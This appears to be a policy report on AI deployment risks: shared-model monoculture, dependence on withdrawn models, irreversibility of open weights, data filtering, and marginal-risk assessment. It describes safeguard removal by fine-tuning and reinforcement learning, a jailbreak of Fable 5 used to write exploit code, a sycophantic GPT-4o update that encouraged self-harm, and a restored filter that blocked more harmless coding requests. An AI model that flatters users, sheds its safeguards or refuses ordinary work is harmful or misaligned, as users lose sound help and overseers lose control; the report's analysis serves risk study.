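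Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the graders accepted wrong answers they would also have given. A company that uses one model to make payments and a second to approve them may therefore get less protection than it would expect from the second model's error rate.

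### The case for sharing a well-tested model

Standardising on one model can also make failures rarer. One hundred organisations that use the same model can pool their money for testing, and a fault one finds can be fixed for all. Suppose this cuts each organisation's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%. The expected number of failures across all of them then falls from one a year to 0.2, and if harm is proportional to the number of failures, expected harm falls to a fifth of what it was.

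If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, as in the hospital example, the expected harm from the shared model is 20 units, ten times that of 100 unrelated models. To match their expected harm, the shared model would need a 0.02% yearly chance of failure, which would make it about 50 times as reliable as each of them.

Some evidence supports standardising. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, where each firm could fill only one position, firms using AI did best with the latest models, which made similar errors but were individually more accurate. Of the AI options, a single shared model was the worst for firms, but the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose to monoculture. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a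 grave risk there, but leaves open other ways of modelling the problem. Real models also tend to share errors, so replacing one model with 100 would bring less independence than the calculation assumes.

For tasks such as drafting letters or answering routine questions, the most accurate model is probably the right choice even if everybody else uses it. Where organisations act as each other's backup, as hospitals and payment networks do, it makes sense for some of them to use a somewhat less accurate model, provided its errors differ from those of the model the others use.

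### Dependence and the cost of withdrawal

In principle, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it at any time. OpenAI tried this on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

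*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the removal. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and 27% expressed emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. But they do show that people who had built their work around a model's habits didn't see a better-performing model as an equivalent replacement.

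OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. OpenAI (2026) said that some users had needed more time to move important uses to another model, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of 800 million users, that would be about 800,000 people. They had two weeks' notice, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another backlash.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 that carried the hashtag of the campaign to save GPT-4o. Activity peaked around the model's final retirement, not its first removal. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative and 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship. Because the posts all used the campaign's hashtag, they represent the model's most committed users.

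Dependence was also one of the problems OpenAI wanted to fix. Wu notes that the company presented less unhealthy emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. The users most at risk from GPT-4o may therefore have objected most to losing it. OpenAI could still have refused to restore the model, and might have done so if the flaw had been more dangerous.

Businesses can also become dependent on open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. According to Smalley's summary of the warning in *US companies’ use of Chinese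 open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

The report's foreword applies those figures to embedded foreign technology in general, with telecoms equipment as the main example, but estimates that replacing AI models would take "months of work". The companies' evidence fits the shorter estimate. DoorDash, a delivery company, told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system but could switch away from most of its others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has an interest in appearing flexible, and the chairs have an interest in making the problem seem urgent because they want Congress to support American open models. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could still take years, mainly because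 many companies may not know that they use one.

Closed models can be just as hard to remove. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on the military use of Claude. The Pentagon planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August. It missed that date because Claude was part of many systems, including a Palantir data platform, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article based on BBC reporting. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move of classified work as nearly complete, and the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

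That took about eight months, compared with DoorDash's estimate of six months for a single open model. The two cases differ too much for a precise comparison, but in both, the time depended on how deeply the model was embedded rather than on who held the weights. Who holds the weights matters more when the developer wants to end access. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models from downloaded weights, without any contract with the developers, and can keep using them if the developers change their terms. Customers of a closed model may have to replace it on the developer's schedule.

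### How to judge integration

An organisation that connects a model to its own systems can assess the resulting risk in four steps. A developer deciding whether to release a model can do only part of this assessment. If it hosts the model, it can see which tools customers describe in their requests. If it publishes the weights, it should assume that some users will give the model every permission they can.

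1. **List the permissions.** Write down everything that the model's accounts and passwords technically allow, whatever its instructions say. Include what it can read, since outsiders may be able to plant instructions there, and any route to the internet.

2. **Find the irreversible actions.** For each permission, ask how long it would take to undo the worst use of it and who would have to cooperate. Programmers can often restore old code in minutes, but recovering a payment depends on the recipient, and nobody can reliably recall a leaked file. Such actions need a limit, a delay or a person's approval. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent that can pay €5,000 at a time can still lose €1.25 million in 250 payments. It needs a daily limit too.

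3. **Map the shared suppliers.** Ask which base model each product uses, who hosts it and which other organisations one relies on in an emergency use the same. Product names are a poor guide. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI, and IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified it. A company that used Composer 2 and kept Moonshot's Kimi as a backup might have thought it had two unrelated suppliers. The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make this step much easier.

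4. **Test a fallback.** Switch the model off for a day and do the normal work with another model or with people. Measure how long the change takes and how many more mistakes occur. If a flaw costs €20,000 a month and replacing the model takes six months, the company loses €120,000 before the flaw is gone. With a fallback that works within a day, it loses less than €1,000. Repeat the test from time to time, because staff who no longer do a task gradually forget how.

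## Checking whether a release can be undone

A company that hosts a model can usually withdraw it within a day or two, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model. A company can't recall published weights, though it may keep some influence over how people use them. Before a release, it is worth working out what the developer could still change a week later and whose help it would need.

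### What happens to published weights

Copies spread as soon as the weights go online. Some people who download a model upload it to other sites, called mirrors, which keep offering it if the original page disappears. Others share the files directly. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people download pieces of a file from each other. NTIA notes that BitTorrent is designed to prevent any one party from controlling it.

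Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. But automated systems may download the same files repeatedly, and a single download can supply a whole company.

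Many of the copies also differ from the original. Some people compress models by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 at four bits, so it fits on a much cheaper machine. Others fine-tune a model or merge it with another, and after a few rounds of this, users may not know where their copy came from. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone in this series of modifications can introduce harmful behaviour, and that responsibility becomes harder to establish.

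Developers cannot trace most private use. Any evidence of it tends to come from the harm it causes. For example, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues.

### Which controls survive

The developer's controls don't all disappear completely. Some of them pass to other companies, and others become optional for whoever holds a copy:

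| Control | What is left of it after an open release |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Companies that host the model can monitor their own customers. Nobody monitors private copies. |
| Filtering | The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but holders can switch it off. |
| Bans | A host can close an account. The user can go to another host or run a copy. |
| Patches | The developer can publish a corrected version, but holders don't have to install it. |
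| Withdrawal | Sharing sites can remove the model. Existing copies keep working. |

A trained refusal is harder to switch off than a separate filter because it is part of the weights. But people who hold the weights can remove it, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Someone who lacks the skill to remove safeguards can download one of these models. Tse and colleagues add that people who hold the weights can also weaken safeguards by accident, as can customers who fine-tune a closed model.

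Labels on AI-generated content have the same problem. A host can add an invisible watermark to every image its model produces, but a person running a private copy can leave it out, which makes deepfakes harder to trace.

Of the outside parties that still have some control, sharing sites can act fastest. Removing a model from Hugging Face won't stop a determined person from getting it, but it makes the model much harder for everyone else to find, which may be enough if the model's flaw mostly harms careless users. Licences mainly restrain large companies. Cloud providers can refuse to offer a model or close the account of a customer who misuses it, but a customer who rents a bare server doesn't have to tell the provider which model is on it.

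Governments can also use export controls, which limit the goods and technology that may go to foreign buyers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips and rented servers needed for the largest models are an obvious candidate, but there is no similar place to intervene when a model is a file that fits on a laptop.

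### Building protection into the weights

Since holders can remove refusals, researchers have tried to make models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place. One approach is to train a finished model to forget it. This has not worked well so far: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the resistance of the best such methods at several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text.)

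The other approach is to remove the relevant texts before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models shared a design and differed mainly in their training data. The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with questions on fairly harmless topics that stand in for the dangerous ones.

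The filter first checked each document against a list of specialist terms. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to pick out harmless documents and put them back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that didn't let them compare the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

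That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost roughly $170 at the rental price Spheron listed in November 2026. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

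Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well, as they might if they could search the web. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. That point is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a long project in which the model helps to combine many sources.

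Several later studies found that protection of this kind grows with the size of the model:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of around 30.
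- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models of proteins with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at those proteins without damaging their performance on others, and the cost of restoring the ability rose with size.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with regular training steps that pushed the model away from medical text. With about 1 billion parameters, reversing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing filtering alone.

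The last result is more limited than it sounds, because twenty times as much text was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the model's training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also retested O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the measured advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse. The evidence for lasting protection is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025.

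Filtering is also poorly suited to some dangers. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a useful assistant, but the programming knowledge that helps attackers also helps people who write and defend software. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as an example of an ability too commercially valuable to give up easily. Casper and colleagues mention an ineffective attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss.

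All these experiments used small models, the largest with about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3. For now, a developer publishing a frontier model should assume that a determined holder will be able to use all of the model's capabilities, and that filtering makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Two withdrawals of closed models

Developers can withdraw closed models. OpenAI did so by reversing its own decision, and Anthropic suspended two models because of a government order.

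OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as eager to please, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The change took effect quickly but only reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version.

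The full rollback took around 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version first, according to a post by Altman reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. About five days passed from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It could correct the mistake quickly because it still had the old version and controlled every copy of the new one.

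Rolling back the GPT‑4o update could not help anyone who had already followed its bad advice during the few days it was live. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Casper and colleagues note that outside evaluators had found the update encouraging self-harm.

The second case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards so that the partners could use it to find and fix security flaws. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

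The Commerce Department's order required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

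The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no unusual ability, because every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. But if it was right, the order removed a monitored model while people could still do the same thing with one that nobody could recall.

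Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026), between 18 and 19 days after the order. Mythos 5's other partners waited while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

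Anthropic had added a filter to the restored Fable 5. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | OpenAI | The US government for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone |
| How long was it available first? | About four days | Three days |
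| How long did the withdrawal take? | About 24 hours | Anthropic began on the day of the order |
| What could people use instead? | The previous GPT-4o | Anthropic's other models |
| What came back? | Not the update, which OpenAI abandoned | Both models, Fable 5 with a stricter filter |
| What couldn't anyone undo? | Advice that users had already followed | Anything users had already learned, and about two and a half weeks of lost work |

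Axios reported that the suspension of the models harmed the cyber defences of some United States allies. Anthropic could still look for misuse that had happened before the suspension, because it had required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days.

These cases suggest that anyone hosting a model should keep the previous version working, practise switching back to it, and know enough about users to withdraw a model from only some of them. Anthropic had to turn a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown because it didn't know its users' nationalities, although collecting that information from everyone would reduce their privacy.

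### What a way back is worth

A developer who hosts a model can still release its weights later, but can't take them back after releasing them. Hosting first therefore preserves a choice, and economists call the value of preserving it option value.

Suppose that opening a model immediately brings a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units, and an additional loss of 150 if the model is dangerous. Hosting it first brings a benefit of 6 and an additional loss of 15 if it is dangerous, because fewer people can misuse it before the developer steps in. If nothing bad turns up during hosting, the developer then opens the model and gains another 3. If the model is dangerous but hosting didn't reveal it, the total loss is again 150.

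| | Safe | Dangerous, and hosting reveals it | Dangerous, but hosting misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 10 | −140 | −140 |
| Host first | 9 | −9 | −141 |

Hosting first is worse by 1 in the first and third columns and better by 131 in the second, so it is the better choice when the chance of discovering a danger is above 1 in 132, or about 0.8%. If hosting always reveals a danger when there is one, opening at once is better only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 0.8%. That threshold rises to about 1.5% if hosting reveals the danger half the time, and to about 7.6% if it does so one time in ten. If hosting could never reveal a danger, opening at once would always be better.

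The numbers are invented, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. Waiting does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, so even a modest chance of finding a problem can justify it. On testing, Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before an open release, because they can't rely on controls afterward.

Hosting a model reveals some dangers better than others. Ordinary users noticed flattery within days, though OpenAI's tests had missed it. But someone planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. Hosting also doesn't show what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards, so the developer has to test that separately before publishing the weights.

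A period of hosting that reveals no danger may also be too little evidence to justify opening the model. Opening it later adds 3 but loses another 135 if the model is dangerous, so it makes sense only if the remaining chance of danger is below about 2.2%. Suppose the developer initially put that chance at 10% and hosting reveals half of all dangers. If none is found, the chance is still about 5%, so the developer should keep the model closed or find a better test.

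### The case for permanence

Many users want open weights partly because a release can't be undone, which the calculation counts only as a drawback. Anyone with their own copy of a model can keep it running unchanged, whatever the developer does, as Airbnb and DoorDash can with their Chinese models. Scientists need this too, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists.

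A release that can't be undone also protects users from governments. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might reasonably prefer a weaker model that no foreign official can switch off. Fable 5's customers had done nothing wrong in June, and most had no say in the dispute. An essay in the Harvard Law Review described the order as a secret letter issued without warning, and called it unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export at all. A senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed, according to S&P Global (2026).

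Supporters of open release can also argue that permanence matters less for risk than it seems, because models quickly become outdated and most of the harm that copies of a model add may come early. In two years, a criminal will probably prefer a newer model to Kimi K3, and software companies will have used newer models to fix many of the flaws that Kimi K3 can find.

This argument is good when applied to hacking, where an attacker's success depends on the quality of the defence. It is weaker for biological weapons. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, its instructions will work just as well in ten years, and they will matter less only if better protection arrives or other sources offer the same help. Ageing would also have to reduce the harm a lot to change the decision. If it cut the loss from 150 to 75, the threshold in the first calculation would rise only from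 0.8% to about 1.8%.

The benefits of permanence are harder to dismiss, but hosting first usually only delays them. They are lost if the developer never opens the model. A successful hosted model earns money, and publishing it would help competitors sell the same thing more cheaply, so users have reason to doubt a promise to open it later. If the developer never does, hosting yields 6 instead of 9 when the model is safe, and opening at once becomes the better choice when the chance of danger is below 3%. A public date and clear conditions for opening would make the promise more credible.

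Users who mainly fear losing access can also keep an older open-weight model as a reserve. Nobody can withdraw it, and the newest and least understood model does not have to be open. This may be enough for routine office work, but it is less useful to people defending computer networks, who may need a model as good as the one their attackers have.

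## Measuring what an open release adds, in risk and in benefit

The calculation above used an invented loss of 150 for openly releasing a dangerous model. To replace it with a real estimate, a developer has to know how much harm people could already do without the model. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add very little harm.

### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

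Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what risk open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so can the internet. They thought that people who disagreed about openness were often answering different questions.

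They proposed six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

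The researchers checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The researchers considered the marginal risk substantial for one of their two examples, fake intimate images. People could already make these with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and users could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person. There were also many real victims and no good defence. For the other example, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they considered the marginal risk low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. The second judgement applies to the models of early 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools.

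The US agency NTIA based its 2024 report on the same idea. The agency counts a risk as marginal only if open models pose more of it than closed models, advanced AI poses more of it than other technology, and a new release would go beyond the open models already available. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so NTIA warned that evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them.

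### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose that 34% of the people who attempt a certain attack would succeed with the help of a new open model. How much the release adds depends on what they would otherwise use. With invented numbers:

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 10% | 24 points |
| Best existing open model | 30% | 4 points |
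| Best closed model, with no safeguards | 40% | Nothing |
| Best closed model, with safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten | 13% | 21 points |

In the last row, nine attackers in ten fall back on web search and one in ten gets the closed model's full help, which gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. A developer who says its model is weaker than the best closed one has therefore shown little about how much risk releasing it would add, unless attackers can easily get around the closed model's safeguards.

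The best existing open model is usually the right baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish a new one, because an attacker would otherwise use the existing model. Web search is a better baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call these post-AI and pre-AI baselines, and find that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

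Some companies also use competitors' models to decide how strict their own safeguards should be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found at least six companies whose safety policies referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly, as of October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

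Williams and colleagues doubt that the overall risk would stay the same. That would happen only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. The risk of accidents is even less likely to stay the same, because bad medical advice from a second model reaches a second group of users. The same doubts apply to publishing weights, because a famous model that is easy to run can help attackers who had never heard of an equally capable older one.

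### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in order to estimate its worst-case risks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build an equally good one from scratch.

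The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while answering specialist questions and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from competitions in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

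They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against open models | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Generally the best, sometimes within the margin of error | One point better on one test, worse on the rest |
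| Biology, outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About the same on average |
| Hacking | Not compared | Equal or worse |

One of the biology tests shows why it matters to remove the safeguards before testing. The test required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version scored higher than the experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

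The hacking training achieved little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code in private, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

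Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They didn't give the other open models the same hostile training, so they probably overestimated the difference between them and gpt-oss. But their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI wanted to release the model, but it published enough of its method and scores for outsiders to see how close the comparison was.

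### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether it would add material risk beyond existing open models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

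- The company tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking, whether it could put that knowledge to use, and how it responded to harmful requests. One set of tests covered text, images and audio in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.
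- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst the model could do.

Thinking Machines concluded that its open model Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 78.0% on hostile prompts in a refusal test called FORTRESS, compared with 36.0% to 77.6% for five other open models and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5.

These scores are good for an open model, but they are of little use for measuring marginal risk, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Scores for the versions with suppressed refusals matter more, and Thinking Machines left them out of both documents. Readers therefore can't check its claim about how Inkling compares with other open models once the safeguards are gone.

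OpenAI treated test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, but Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of running and customising it, could make harm easier. A model that scores no higher than others on biology tests might still help an attacker more if it can analyse a photograph of a failed experiment.

Thinking Machines had a commercial reason to want a favourable answer. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation and offers Inkling on Tinker, its own fine-tuning service. The article also reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. Publishing Kimi K2.5 therefore helped another company build a new open model, and comparing test scores on the day Kimi K2.5 was released would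 not have captured that effect.

### How small increases add up

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, and Thinking Machines compared Inkling with those of mid-2026. Both companies could be right that their own model added little, even if open models as a group became much more dangerous during that year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable. If every release adds 5% to the level of risk left by the previous one, the risk after 14 releases is 1.05^14 = 1.98 times what it was at the start. Seven developers with two releases each could do that in a year.

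The 14 developers might not notice a 5% increase. If the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous knowledge, that increase is two percentage points. Some margins of error in OpenAI's gpt-oss study were several points wide, so each developer could honestly report no clear difference from existing models.

The example assumes that every release raises the risk, but many don't. A model that only matches the best existing one adds almost nothing. Defences also improve. Five releases a year like those in the example would raise the risk by 28% a year, and defenders would have to cut it by about 22% a year to keep it level. That may be realistic for software, which companies can patch, but it would be much harder for biology.

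Williams and colleagues compare the developers to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker over a career. If exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer, each mine can argue that its precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept of marginal risk because it "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". NTIA uses the concept, but also warns that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

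The developers reasonably reply that a company that withholds its model while others publish similar ones gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm. This is true of one company's decision, but it doesn't justify a rule that lets every company release on the same grounds.

### Fixed baselines, re-testing and attacker profiles

One remedy is to measure every release against the same starting point, such as the tools available in 2023, and to set a ceiling on the total increase in risk. If each release raised risk by 5% and the ceiling were 20%, the fourth release would exceed it, since 1.05^4 is about 1.22. Williams and colleagues mention a stricter principle from European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Such a rule would keep increases from accumulating, but it might also block every open model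 that was better than the last at anything dangerous.

A fixed baseline, unlike a moving one, could lead a developer to withhold a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. It makes sense to report both the increase over existing models, which shows what releasing this model would change, and the increase since 2023, which shows whether the total has become too high. Somebody also has to act on that total, and no single developer can do much to reduce it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

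In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues tell developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. This keeps a company from relying on an outdated assessment of its own model, but what other companies publish doesn't trigger a retest. Tse and colleagues account for that separately, by asking developers to review from time to time whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

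The framework also sets the amount of testing by comparing an open model with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a lighter check. This baseline also moves, so as closed models improve, a more dangerous open model can qualify for the lighter check. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open models and would benefit from lighter checks.

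Comparisons between releases also need to assume the same attacker. If one developer tests its model with an expert team and another assumes a beginner, the second model may look safer only because nobody tried as hard to misuse it. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

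Assessing an open model against one type of user is not enough, because beginners can download versions that experts have already altered. A developer should therefore test how far an expert could alter the model, and then ask what a beginner could do with the altered version.

### The case for open weights

Lambert and Xu wrote *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) in the week after the US government restricted Anthropic's models. They argue that open source has served education, innovation and competition for more than three decades. Students can learn from it freely, inventors can build on it without a large bill or a lawsuit, and newcomers can challenge dominant companies, as the free operating system Linux challenged Windows. They see Anthropic and OpenAI as a "duopoly" in AI, and open models as the only counterweight for startups, universities and businesses. They accept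 that open models approaching the frontier need monitoring, but expect restrictions to drive other countries towards Chinese models.

Lambert and Xu's figures, such as more than $8 trillion in economic benefits, are for open-source software, and AI models may not follow the same pattern. They also argue that openness makes AI safer because more engineers can find and fix faults. No one can find a fault in a model by reading its trillions of weights, the way programmers can by reading code, but outsiders can still test an open model thoroughly and retrain it, for instance to remove political censorship.

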